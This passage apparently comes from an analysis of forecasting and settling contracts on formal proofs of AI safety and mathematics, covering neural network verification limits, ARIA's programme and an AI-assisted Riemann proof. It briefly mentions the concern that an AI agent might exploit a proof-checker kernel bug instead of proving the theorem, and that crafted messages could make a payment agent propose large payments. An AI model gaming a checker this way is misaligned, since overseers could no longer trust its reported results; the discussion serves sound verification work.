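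### The case that the model of the world is the weak point

The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds turned down an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He supports the research as one approach among several, but he doesn't believe any of the proposals would guarantee safety, because safety depends on the people and institutions around a system as well as on the system. As an exercise, he suggested writing a specification and a world model for a biology laboratory that prevent dangerous outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies how to prevent pandemics.

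Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers never have a complete symbolic description of a physical machine. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that part of the lander's computer design was free of errors. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even rule out a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would leave most of the risk.

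Dickson also considers a DNA synthesizer with a proof that it never makes anything harmful. He argues that someone would have to simulate a new virus inside a human body for years to predict exactly what it would do. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 simulated minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

This argument shows that an exact prediction is out of reach, but a proof of safety may not need one. The synthesizer could refuse every sequence that is not on an approved list, and proving that it does so would require no biology. However, it would also block most new research, which is the difficulty in Hatfield-Dodds's exercise. Cautious specifications are easier to prove because they forbid many harmless things, but this gives users a reason to switch to a machine without the proof.

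Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, that each branch of engineering has its own formal rules, and that people can design systems to be easy to verify. He also pointed to experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026. They were right, since by late 2026 AI had settled problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help find proofs. Better theorem provers don't resolve his doubt that AI would soon supply the models and measurements that a proof about the physical world needs.

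Both sides accept that a proof holds only relative to a model, but they disagree about whether such a proof counts as a guarantee of safety. A contract can't leave that question to the judge, because traders on the two sides could agree about every fact and still expect different verdicts.

### Why simple bounds fail on large networks

A neural network's weights and arithmetic describe it completely, so a proof about its outputs doesn't require a model of the world. The obstacle to such a proof is the size of the calculation.

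The simplest method replaces each number in the network with an interval certain to contain it, then calculates an interval for each later number. But intervals don't record how numbers are related. Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where x is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts the largest possible x from the smallest and the smallest from the largest, giving a range of −1 to 1.

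Errors of this kind multiply from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, use a small example that extends easily to a deep network. Let each layer turn two numbers into

(x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

Two such layers give back the original numbers, and so do a hundred. If both inputs are between −1 and 1, the outputs after a hundred layers are too. But each layer makes the intervals √2 times wider, so the method concludes only that the outputs lie within

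±(√2)¹⁰⁰ = ±2⁵⁰ ≈ ±1.1 quadrillion.

This bound is correct but useless. Many real networks rescale their numbers between layers, which stops the intervals from growing without limit. The intervals can still become so wide that they rule out none of the values the layer could produce.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw the same effect in networks that recognize handwritten digits. They divided each network between two graphics processors and used simple intervals for some of the steps. Their bounds matched those of a better method almost exactly for a two-layer network, but differed by up to 5.6 for four layers and up to 792 for six.

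The better method, CROWN, expresses each bound in terms of the original inputs, so x − x correctly comes out as zero. If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into two cases, one with a given neuron on and one with it off, and then split those cases again. This eventually gives an answer, but 1,000 undecided neurons can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰¹. For networks built from the most common kind of neuron, the problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

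Rounding is also a problem for language models. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order between runs, and rounding then makes the results slightly different. Omohundro suggested that intervals could cover this too. Another participant in that discussion replied that for a model with 405 billion weights, the intervals would be too wide to mean anything.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier which only feeds in inputs and reads outputs must, in the worst case, try every input. The paper proposes translating the model into a weighted automaton, a simpler kind of machine that computer scientists know how to analyse. But it does this only for a model with a single layer, and the translation uses a table with a row and a column for every text up to some length. With 100,000 possible tokens and a limit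 of two tokens, the table has about 10²⁰ entries.

Their proof sketch also mistakenly divides by the total weight twice when it computes a weighted average, the main operation in these models. Averaging two values of 1, each with weight 1, therefore gives 1/2 instead of 1. Dropping the second division fixes this. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step, which is a good reason for a contract to require a computer-checked proof even from experts in verification.

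### What people had verified by late 2026

The most common result about neural networks is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input alters the network's answer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof of this kind for a network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. Such a proof covers only one photograph and small changes to it, and it doesn't show that the network labels the photograph correctly. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that if people could define correctness mathematically, they probably wouldn't need a neural network. Researchers therefore prove other properties, for example that a network is robust or that a lending model ignores sensitive information about applicants.

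Neural network verification already has some of what a market needs. Its annual competition uses one standard file format for weights and another for specifications. A verifier reports that the property holds, produces a counterexample or runs out of time. But a report that the property holds is usually the output of a large program running on graphics processors, not a proof that a small independent checker can confirm, so a contract would have to specify whether that output is enough. None of these results comes close to proving a property of a full-size language model over all its inputs.

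People have verified much more of the ordinary software that surrounds AI models. HACMS, a research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA, built vehicles with verified components, including the seL4 kernel. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that these components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with a crew.

People can disagree about what a proof covers even after software has been formally verified. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software announced five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, which uses formal verification (*We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, 2026). CE Labs replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Both claims could be true if the faults were in parts of the libraries that the proofs didn't cover. A contract on whether "the library" is verified could have resolved yes or no.

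AI is reducing the human effort that formal verification takes. Ehrenborg's *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* describes tests in which language models received only a specification and had to write both the program and its proof. They succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (another verification language), and 82% in Dafny, though the tasks differed between languages. A second test used a cryptography library that people rely on, where some functions take a human expert days to verify. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are better read as a minimum for what AI can do now.

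### What ARIA changed

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

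The first change came in November 2025. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time and first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Paying a team to train specialized AI for verification no longer seemed worthwhile, because general models would soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

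It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which proved wrong. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published the revised thesis in May 2026. She thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI instead. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Under a 2026 funding call, teams were to verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they could, and others were to attack the results.

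Ammann still hopes to verify systems in which a neural network controls a physical process, using certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. One classic certificate is a quantity, similar to energy, that falls at every step until the system reaches a safe state. But the programme's first demonstrations will be of software that AI helps to write and verify. For someone pricing contracts, this makes a verified firewall by 2030 more likely, but it is little evidence about whether anyone will verify a language model.

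The revised thesis also addresses some of the critics' concerns. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people's trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so humans must check these carefully. She adds that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it describes the system in front of them. Dickson had made the same point about chatbots, because a customer who uses one over the internet can't see which program is answering.

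### The wager on an unpickable lock

In 2024 Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, who both co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published a list of projects that could demonstrate provable safety. One was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would attempt this, or that the design or manufacture would fail, or that someone would pick the lock. He offered to bet up to $10,000 at odds of ten to one. Omohundro said he wasn't into betting, but Goldhaber accepted, putting up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

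The bet has two stages. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a mechanical lock design with a formal proof that nobody can pick it mechanically, and someone has manufactured at least three consistent copies. If the lock meets those conditions, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if any attempt succeeds.

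Goldhaber first objected to the requirement for three copies, since even one prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock that can be made only once is of little practical use, and that someone might bend a part during a public challenge. They also agreed that the design must allow at least a thousand different keys and that the pickers must see it in advance, so that the lock can't rely on secrecy.

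The bet ends neutrally if it is unclear whether anyone really manufactured the lock, or if nobody makes a credible attempt to pick it. Each man then gives half his stake to a charity they both approve, $500 from Goldhaber and $5,000 from Hatfield-Dodds. So if a verified lock did exist and both men counted the donation as a loss, Hatfield-Dodds would want an attempt only if he thought the pickers had at least a 45% chance. Goldhaber would want an attempt unless he was about 95% sure that it would succeed.

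The two bettors did not define picking. Another participant asked whether a custom-built device that worked the lock in some unexpected way would count. Someone answered that a good definition was a large part of what the proof had to supply, so an arbiter should judge afterwards whether the lock's designers had chosen an adequate one. The bettors chose Raemon as arbiter. He is a member of the Lightcone team, which runs the forum where they were arguing. Raemon accepted but expected to follow a majority vote of the team because he did not know the field well. If he is unavailable, the team will decide or nominate someone else.

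About six months later, Goldhaber wrote that he put his chance of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to have started by then and none had. At these odds he breaks even at 1/11, or about 9%, so he no longer had much reason to like the bet, but he didn't concede. The bet was still open in early December 2026, less than four weeks before the first test. There was no public sign of a verified design, so Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win.

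A lock that appeared in 2026 shows why the definition matters. *The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, 2026) describes a design by the engineer Shane Wighton in which turning the key moves the whole mechanism out of a picker's reach. Omohundro had proposed a similar lock that separates the part that reads the key from the part that checks it. Somebody defeated Wighton's lock within weeks, according to Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026). Readers then argued about whether any lock could be unpickable. One said such locks exist only "if we limit the effort you’re allowed to spend". Wighton's lock apparently had no formal proof, so it has no bearing on the bet. But a proof would have needed to state that limit, and the readers couldn't agree on one.

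Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds could leave a central term open because they trusted each other and the arbiter. Thousands of strangers trading on the same question would need a fuller written definition of that term.

### A sample contract

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The model reads invoices and emails and proposes payments. A small program, the payment gate, decides which of them reach the bank. A contract on whether anyone will prove this system safe might have these terms:

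| Matter | Term |
| --- | --- |
| System | The model's weights, the program that runs them and the payment gate, as deployed on January 15, 2027. The contract lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone alters the file. |
| Specification | Whatever messages the system receives, unsigned payments never total more than $1,000 in any 24 hours. A payment is signed if it carries a valid signature from the approver's key. A Lean file gives the exact statement. |
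| Proof checker | A named version of Lean and one independent checker must both accept the proof, using at most $100,000 of computing. |
| Axioms | Lean's three standard axioms and no others. |
| Hardware | The proof may assume that the processor, memory and clock work as their manuals describe. Physical tampering and theft of the approver's key don't count as violations. |
| YES | Someone publishes a valid proof by December 31, 2035. Checking and disputes may take another year. |
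| NO | Someone demonstrates a violation on a copy of the system, or nobody publishes a valid proof in time. |
| Judge | Three experts whom a named university appoints, with a second university as a substitute. They may not trade. |
| Empty specification | The judges cancel the contract if the specification rules nothing out. |
| Retirement | The contract continues. A custodian keeps a copy of every file until 2037. |

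The specification limits the daily total because a limit on each payment would let the agent send a thousand payments of $999. The specification still allows the agent to pay a swindler $1,000 a day. If traders discover such a weakness later, the judges should not change the wording, because traders have priced the contract as written.

A proof could show that the gate blocks excessive payments whatever the model proposes. The contract accepts such a proof, which would hold for any weights. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying safety for a whole system when its parts are hard to specify, and the company cares about the money in its account. Both points support accepting the proof, though some traders may object that it shows nothing about the model. A second contract could leave out the gate and require a proof about the weights alone. It would have to fix the order in which the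 processor adds numbers, or require a proof that covers every order. It would probably resolve NO within days, when someone found a message that made the model propose a large payment. The difference between the two contracts' prices would show how much of the expected safety comes from the gate.

The fingerprints should identify the machine code that the system runs, not only the source code. Otherwise the proof also depends on the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, and the contract should say so. Fingerprints can't show that the company's servers run the same files. An auditor could check the servers from time to time, but the contract is settled using the custodian's copy, so YES would not mean that the company's live system is safe.

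A specification can be empty by accident. The Lean file might make contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows, or it might describe a gate that never sends a payment. Before trading begins, the judges should therefore produce an altered system that violates the specification and check that the real system can make a legitimate payment. If a trader later shows that the specification is empty, the judges cancel the contract before anyone collects. Each YES share then receives its average price over the 30 days before the challenge, and each NO share receives the rest of the dollar. The judges may cancel only for emptiness, not because they find the specification too weak, since traders would then also be betting on the judges' opinions.

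The company will probably replace the model long before 2035. A proof that holds for any weights would still apply to the new model if the gate and the rest of the software stayed the same, but a proof about the old weights would not. The contract counts either kind, provided it covers the deposited system. Retiring that system would lower the price of YES. If the contract were instead cancelled on retirement, the price would estimate the chance of a proof if the system stays in use, but the company could cancel a losing bet by switching the system off. Under the terms in the table, the company could buy NO and then retire the system to discourage anyone from verifying it, so the contract should bar the company and its staff from trading.

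## What proofs in mathematics show about forecasting and settlement

Nobody has yet proved a safety property of a full-size language model over all its inputs, so there is no record of how long such proofs take. But mathematicians have posed exact questions and waited for proofs for centuries, and their experience gives some idea of how well people forecast proofs. Since November 2026, that experience has also included a famous proof that would settle some contracts at once and others only years later.

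### How long conjectures stay open

In 2014, the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and noted when they were posed and resolved. It updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* explains that the group used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which compares the number of conjectures resolved at each age with the number that had stayed open until then. The estimator includes conjectures that are still open, so the result doesn't depend only on the solved ones. By this estimate, the share still open halves about every 117 years.

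The curve is close to exponential, which means that a conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being solved each year, however old it is. The formula for the price of an open-ended YES share also assumes that this chance is constant. At this rate and a 5% annual return, a YES share in a conjecture that is certain to be proved eventually is worth only about 11 cents.

Bergal warns that the list is a biased sample. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. But a conjecture can also become famous because it is hard, which would make the estimate too long for ordinary problems.

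A simpler method uses only the conjecture's age. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as one attempt, a conjecture that has been open for 20 years has a 1/22 chance, or 4.5%, of falling in the next year. Over k years, the chance is

k/(n + k + 1).

In late 2022, a forecaster applied this rule to 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia. The rule gave 90% intervals of 6 to 16 solutions within three years and 11 to 24 within five. The AI Impacts half-life implies only about four in three years, because it gives young conjectures no better chance of being solved than old ones.

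The five-year period runs until late 2027, so it includes the day in October 2026 when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. The predicted ranges are based on treating each conjecture as an independent draw, which is a poor assumption when one AI model can work on all of them. For the same reason, someone who holds contracts on fifty different proofs may in effect have made one large bet on the next model.

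### Forecasting the Riemann proof

By 2026, the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years. Laplace's rule gave it a 1 in 169 chance of being proved in the next year, about the same as the AI Impacts rate of 0.6%. The AI Impacts half-life implied an even chance of a proof by 2143, and Laplace's rule implied one by 2194. Human forecasters expected a proof much sooner.

Forecasters had been right about the answer but had much more trouble with the date. In late 2024, 63 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* gave a 92% chance that the hypothesis would turn out true if somebody settled it by 2100.

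*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), another Metaculus question, stood at 38% in November 2025. At that time, the median date from 21 forecasters on a related question was December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and September 2072 for P versus NP. In February 2026, the 16 traders on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put 75% on "No proof". In June, Manifold traders gave a 42% chance that an AI would settle the hypothesis before 2035, according to Coinrithm, a site that collects market prices.

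Forecasts for AI and the Millennium problems as a group were less distant. In January 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2033, though only 14 people had answered. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* was priced at 35%, with 11 traders.

The evidence changed quickly in the second half of 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that an AI model resolved a problem in July that had been open since 1939, and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. In September, OpenAI solved another Millennium Prize Problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The papers it released in October included a proof of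 the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

Anthropic had also reported asking Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and getting a smaller new result instead. A forecaster could reasonably have treated this as a failure or as a sign of progress.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that Metaculus forecasters moved their estimate from the 2040s in July to 2035 just before the announcement on November 20. About a month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*.

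Mowshowitz cautions that it is slightly unfair to treat 2035 as the forecasters' view that week, because many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date. An updated estimate would probably have been somewhat earlier than 2035, but still far from 2026. Outdated forecasts are likely to be a problem on any question that may run for decades, since a late update barely affects a forecaster's score.

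Forecasters who estimated 2035 could still have thought a proof in 2026 was possible. If they thought a proof was equally likely in every month, with a 50% chance by 2035, they gave it about a 0.9% chance in any 40-day period. Claude's forecast for a 40-day window was much lower, at 0.05%, and it described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Both historical rules give about 0.065% for 40 days, so Claude's answer was close to that of someone who knew the conjecture's age but nothing about the progress of AI in 2026.

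Claude later reviewed its mistakes and said the biggest was not treating the question itself as evidence. People are more likely to ask whether a proof will appear in the next 40 days if one may already exist. A sudden large order for YES shares can also suggest that a proof already exists.

One surprise can't show that forecasters were badly calibrated, because events with a 0.9% chance sometimes happen. The repeated moves towards earlier dates are more suspicious, because a forecaster who expects to move her estimate earlier next month should move it now. However, even good forecasters' estimates of a date will often move earlier when the event is in fact close.

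Some people knew about the proof before the public did. Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarizes, dates the proof of a more general form of the hypothesis to November 16, four days before the release. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge discussed the timing of the announcement with Anthropic's leadership. A contract with a November 18 deadline would therefore have resolved NO although the proof already existed, and anyone who knew about the proof could have profited by trading a contract with a later deadline.

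### The market on P versus NP

After the Riemann proof, traders turned to P versus NP. On Kalshi, the price of a contract that someone would resolve it before 2028 rose from about 5% to over 50% within a week. In May, the 83 traders on Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?* had given AI a 45% chance, even though that market's deadline was 22 years later.

The Riemann proof wasn't the only news that week. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture on November 23 and that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The conjecture concerns calculations that use only additions, multiplications and constants. It states that the number of steps needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of an n × n grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of n. Anthropic proved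 that the number of steps is at least

exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0.

This grows faster than any fixed power of n, but much more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method. Since the late 1970s, researchers have considered the conjecture a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP, so it was more direct evidence about P versus NP than the Riemann proof was.

A rise from 5% to 50% changes the odds from 19 to 1 against to even. That rise was justified only if the week's news was 19 times as likely if somebody was going to settle P versus NP before 2028 as if nobody was. The cost of tying up money until the market settles can't explain much of the change. With 13 months to go and a 5% return available elsewhere, traders would gain nothing by correcting prices within a certain range, but that range is only about five cents wide.

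Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction, but thinks the earlier price should have been above 5% and has no strong opinion on the new one. The prices for other deadlines looked worse. A contract on a resolution before 2027 stood at 16% with 37 days left, which Mowshowitz considers too high, while the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 seemed much too low. If the 2028 price was 50%, the prices implied a 40% chance of a resolution during 2027, given none before. Someone who believed that should also have expected a good chance of a resolution in the following years. Traders seem to have become more optimistic mainly about the nearest deadlines.

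### A proof that nobody understands

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof within a day, and their statement describes four checks. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the same four as questions eight days before the proof came out:

1. The formal statement has to match the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained one that experts had examined carefully.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
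3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one.
4. The proof has to be valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported file.

Two of the checkers used for the fourth step have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), people wanted such checkers because they worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof, instead of proving the theorem. AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and several turned up in the kernel. Breitner has seen no agent try to exploit one without being told to, but wrote one of the verified checkers that summer and autumn.

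A contract written in 2025 could not have named Breitner's checker, which did not exist yet. A contract that named only the Lean kernel of that time might have paid out on a proof that exploited a bug in that kernel. A clause that lets the judges add newer checkers would help, as long as they can't use it to change the claim.

None of these checks explains why the Riemann hypothesis is true. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, experts can't make sense of the argument that Alpöge sketched in the accompanying note. One of them wrote that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a different one that people could read, written by hand in the traditional way by Alessandro Masullo. Torres notes that readers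 using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet treated the problem as settled for its prize. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require formal publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance before the institute will consider a solution.

On December 4, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance. But its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defends the rules, even though they were written when formal verification was far less developed. The rules' principles concern "correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and the institute still values an unhurried evaluation. It looks forward to a "struggle to establish a rigorous human understanding" of the result.

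This is sensible for an organization that offers prizes to encourage mathematical understanding. But traders in a market that relies on the institute have to forecast both when someone will find a proof and how long people will take to understand and accept it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010. The same delay for the Riemann hypothesis would put the award in about 2034.

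### Which contracts would pay

Kalshi's contracts on the next Millennium Prize resolve to YES only if the Clay Mathematics Institute announces an award before the deadline, according to *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, a Solflare page that offers the contracts through a cryptocurrency wallet. A peer-reviewed paper isn't enough without the institute's verification, but an award still counts if the winner declines the money.

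The institute's two-year rule makes some of these contracts nearly worthless. To win a prize before 2028, a solution must have been published before 2026, yet YES for "before 2028" was still at 13 cents in June 2026. If positions earned no interest, the cost of tying up money until the contract settled could account for about seven cents of that. The rest may reflect thin trading, or people who had read the contract but not the institute's rules. The Riemann proof has almost certainly not started the two-year period, because Alpöge released a short note and computer code instead of a journal article. If a journal publishes the proof in 2027, the "before 2030" contract is the first that could pay out because of it.

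Kalshi's rules also exclude a counterexample or disproof unless a particular market allows it, which could cause a dispute over Navier–Stokes. Scientific American reported in September that OpenAI's proof shows the equations can "blow up", with a fluid reaching infinite speed. Someone holding NO could call that a disproof of the claim that solutions stay smooth. But the institute's official description of the problem requires a proof of either smoothness or breakdown, so a YES holder could reply that OpenAI had proved one of the original statements.

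The P versus NP contract must work differently, or traders must think it does. If it required a Millennium Prize, a price above 50% for a 2028 deadline would make no sense, since nobody had published an accepted solution by the end of 2025.

Polymarket's wording was less clear. According to Struct's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025?*, YES would win if the institute announced an award "or otherwise that any one of these problems has been solved". This could mean that the institute has to announce the solution, or only that the problem has to be solved, with the institute as the main source of evidence. Orrery's *Resolution Risk* lists the market as resolved NO, which was correct under both readings because the deadline passed before the proof. A market with the same wording and a deadline of December 2026 would probably end in a dispute, because the institute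 acknowledged in its December statement that Alpöge had announced a formally verified proof, but didn't declare the problem solved.

Manifold's questions vary even more, because any user can write one. *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* relied on the institute to judge validity, and its deadline also passed before the proof. *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, which has a later deadline and stood at 3% in April 2026, goes by the date a proof is publicly released and can stay open past its deadline while people check the proof.

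| Question | What YES (or a date) requires | Effect of the checked Riemann proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kalshi: next Millennium Prize | An award by the Clay Mathematics Institute | None until the institute acts |
| Manifold: OpenAI first, before 2027 | Strong evidence of the first valid proof, dated by its release | Points to NO at once, because Anthropic's mathematician released first |
| Manifold: human or AI, by 2028 | Peer review, a prestigious journal and recognition by experts | None until a journal publishes it |
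| Manifold: AI, before 2032 | A journal, general acceptance and credit to the AI as principal solver | May fail on the question of credit |
| Metaculus: AI working independently | A peer-reviewed journal and an AI that operated independently | Probably doesn't count, because Alpöge guided Claude |
| Manifold: does P = NP? | A widely accepted proof that P equals NP | None, as it concerns another problem |

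The condition about credit could be the hardest to satisfy. Quanta Magazine reports that thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which says that credit for a proof belongs to people and never to automated systems. Anthropic lists Claude as an author on papers, while OpenAI signs its results with the company's name. The market could therefore resolve NO even if an AI did nearly all the work on a proof that every mathematician accepts, because the authors listed in the journal were human.

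Who was first can be just as contentious. Before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. Using the public release date avoids the need to resolve such a dispute.

Kalshi's terms also bar anyone who holds important non-public information from trading. This protects ordinary traders from someone with an unpublished proof. But it also bars provers from buying YES shares before they publish, so they would need a separate bounty to be paid for their work.

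### From conjectures to AI systems

The Riemann hypothesis has stayed the same for 167 years, so each attempt to prove it could build on earlier ones. A company may replace an AI model after two years. At the AI Impacts rate, the chance of a proof in that time is 1.2%. Even if a proof had a 50% chance of arriving within nine years, the chance in the first two would be only 14%. People could keep working on a proof after the model was retired, but they would have much less reason to.

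Laplace's rule is no help with a specification written yesterday, because its estimate depends on how much time counts as one attempt. If each year is an attempt, the rule gives a 50% chance of a proof in the first year. If each month is, it gives 92%. This choice hardly matters for an old conjecture.

Proving a particular property of one model may also attract less effort than the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians worked on because it was famous and connected to much of their field. Perhaps nobody outside the developer will care about the proof. But engineers can choose a system that is easier to reason about, while mathematicians can't change the prime numbers. For the payment gate in the sample contract, the developer's budget and the skill of its engineers would be a better basis for forecasting the proof date than any record of famous conjectures.

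The AI models that find proofs in mathematics can also work on software, so a breakthrough in one field is evidence about the other. This evidence matters most when an exact statement already exists and only the proof is missing. After a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a trader might reasonably raise her estimate for the payment gate but leave her estimate for "this chatbot never harms anyone" almost unchanged.

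The same difference affects settlement. The Lean community could certify the Riemann proof in a day partly because experts had already agreed on the formal statement. Nobody gains much by misstating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, but a developer might gain from a weak safety specification that is easy to prove. Independent experts should therefore examine the specification before trading starts, when they don't yet know which side a mistake would favour.

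The Clay institute hopes that people will learn new mathematics from a proof, but a safety contract has less reason to wait for that kind of understanding. A company that uses the payment gate mainly needs to know that unauthorized payments stay below the limit, and a proof of 17 million lines can establish this even if nobody can follow it. People still have to understand the specification and the assumptions about the hardware. If the contract also required two years of scrutiny of the proof itself, the company might replace the system before the contract paid out.
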